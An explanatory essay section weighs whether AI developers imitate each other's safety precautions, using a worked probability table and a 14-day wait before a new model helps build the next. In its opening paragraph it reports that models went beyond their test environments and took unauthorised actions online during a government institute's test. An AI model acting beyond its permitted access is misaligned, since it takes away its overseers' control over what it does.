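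### Telling imitation from coincidence

When several companies adopt the same precaution within a few months, they may be reacting to the same events. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in early August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. Any sensible company would have tightened its controls after that, even if no rival had done so first.

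More than a thousand people from several companies signed the July letter on pacing AI development. If staff everywhere want the same precaution, their employers may all adopt it without following one another. But staff can also spread a practice from one company to another, as Amodei says Anthropic's recruits do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals might then copy it because they overestimate how much recruits care.

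A calculation with invented numbers shows why some cases deserve more weight than others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that rivals follow a leader's example. The table shows how that estimate should change after a rival copies a precaution or fails to.

| The leader's precaution | Chance a rival does the same if examples matter | Chance if examples don't matter | Belief if the rival does it | Belief if it doesn't |
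|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap step that governments also want | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| A costly pause without outside pressure | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

The spread of frameworks is mostly evidence of the kind in the top row, so even a dozen of them should change few minds. A single case of one developer copying another's pause would be far more persuasive. The lack of such a case is only weak evidence against imitation, because companies would usually refuse to make so large a sacrifice even if examples did influence them. Ignoring a practice that requires little sacrifice, as eight companies apparently did with the senior risk executive, is stronger evidence against it.

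Good evidence would therefore be a rival adopting a costly precaution soon after the leader does, with no accident, law or commercial benefit to explain it. The evidence would be stronger if the rival had argued against such precautions, as Meta has. Internal records could also show a company's reasons directly, so that nobody had to infer them from dates. For example, an executive might have written that the company should delay a model because Anthropic had done so. The antitrust lawsuit filed in September might eventually produce such records, because the accused companies may have to hand over messages about why they slowed down.

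Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Whether rivals adopt the same wait could provide a cleaner test sooner, because no law requires it, customers gain nothing obvious from it, and Anthropic did not adopt it in response to an accident. A company that trained such a model every three months would also have to do without its newest model's help in that research for about 15% of the year.

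If OpenAI or Google adopted the same wait this winter, Anthropic's example would be the most likely reason. Anthropic's influence will be harder to judge if Congress takes up Amodei's proposal for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, because companies might then adopt a short wait voluntarily, hoping to avoid a longer one.
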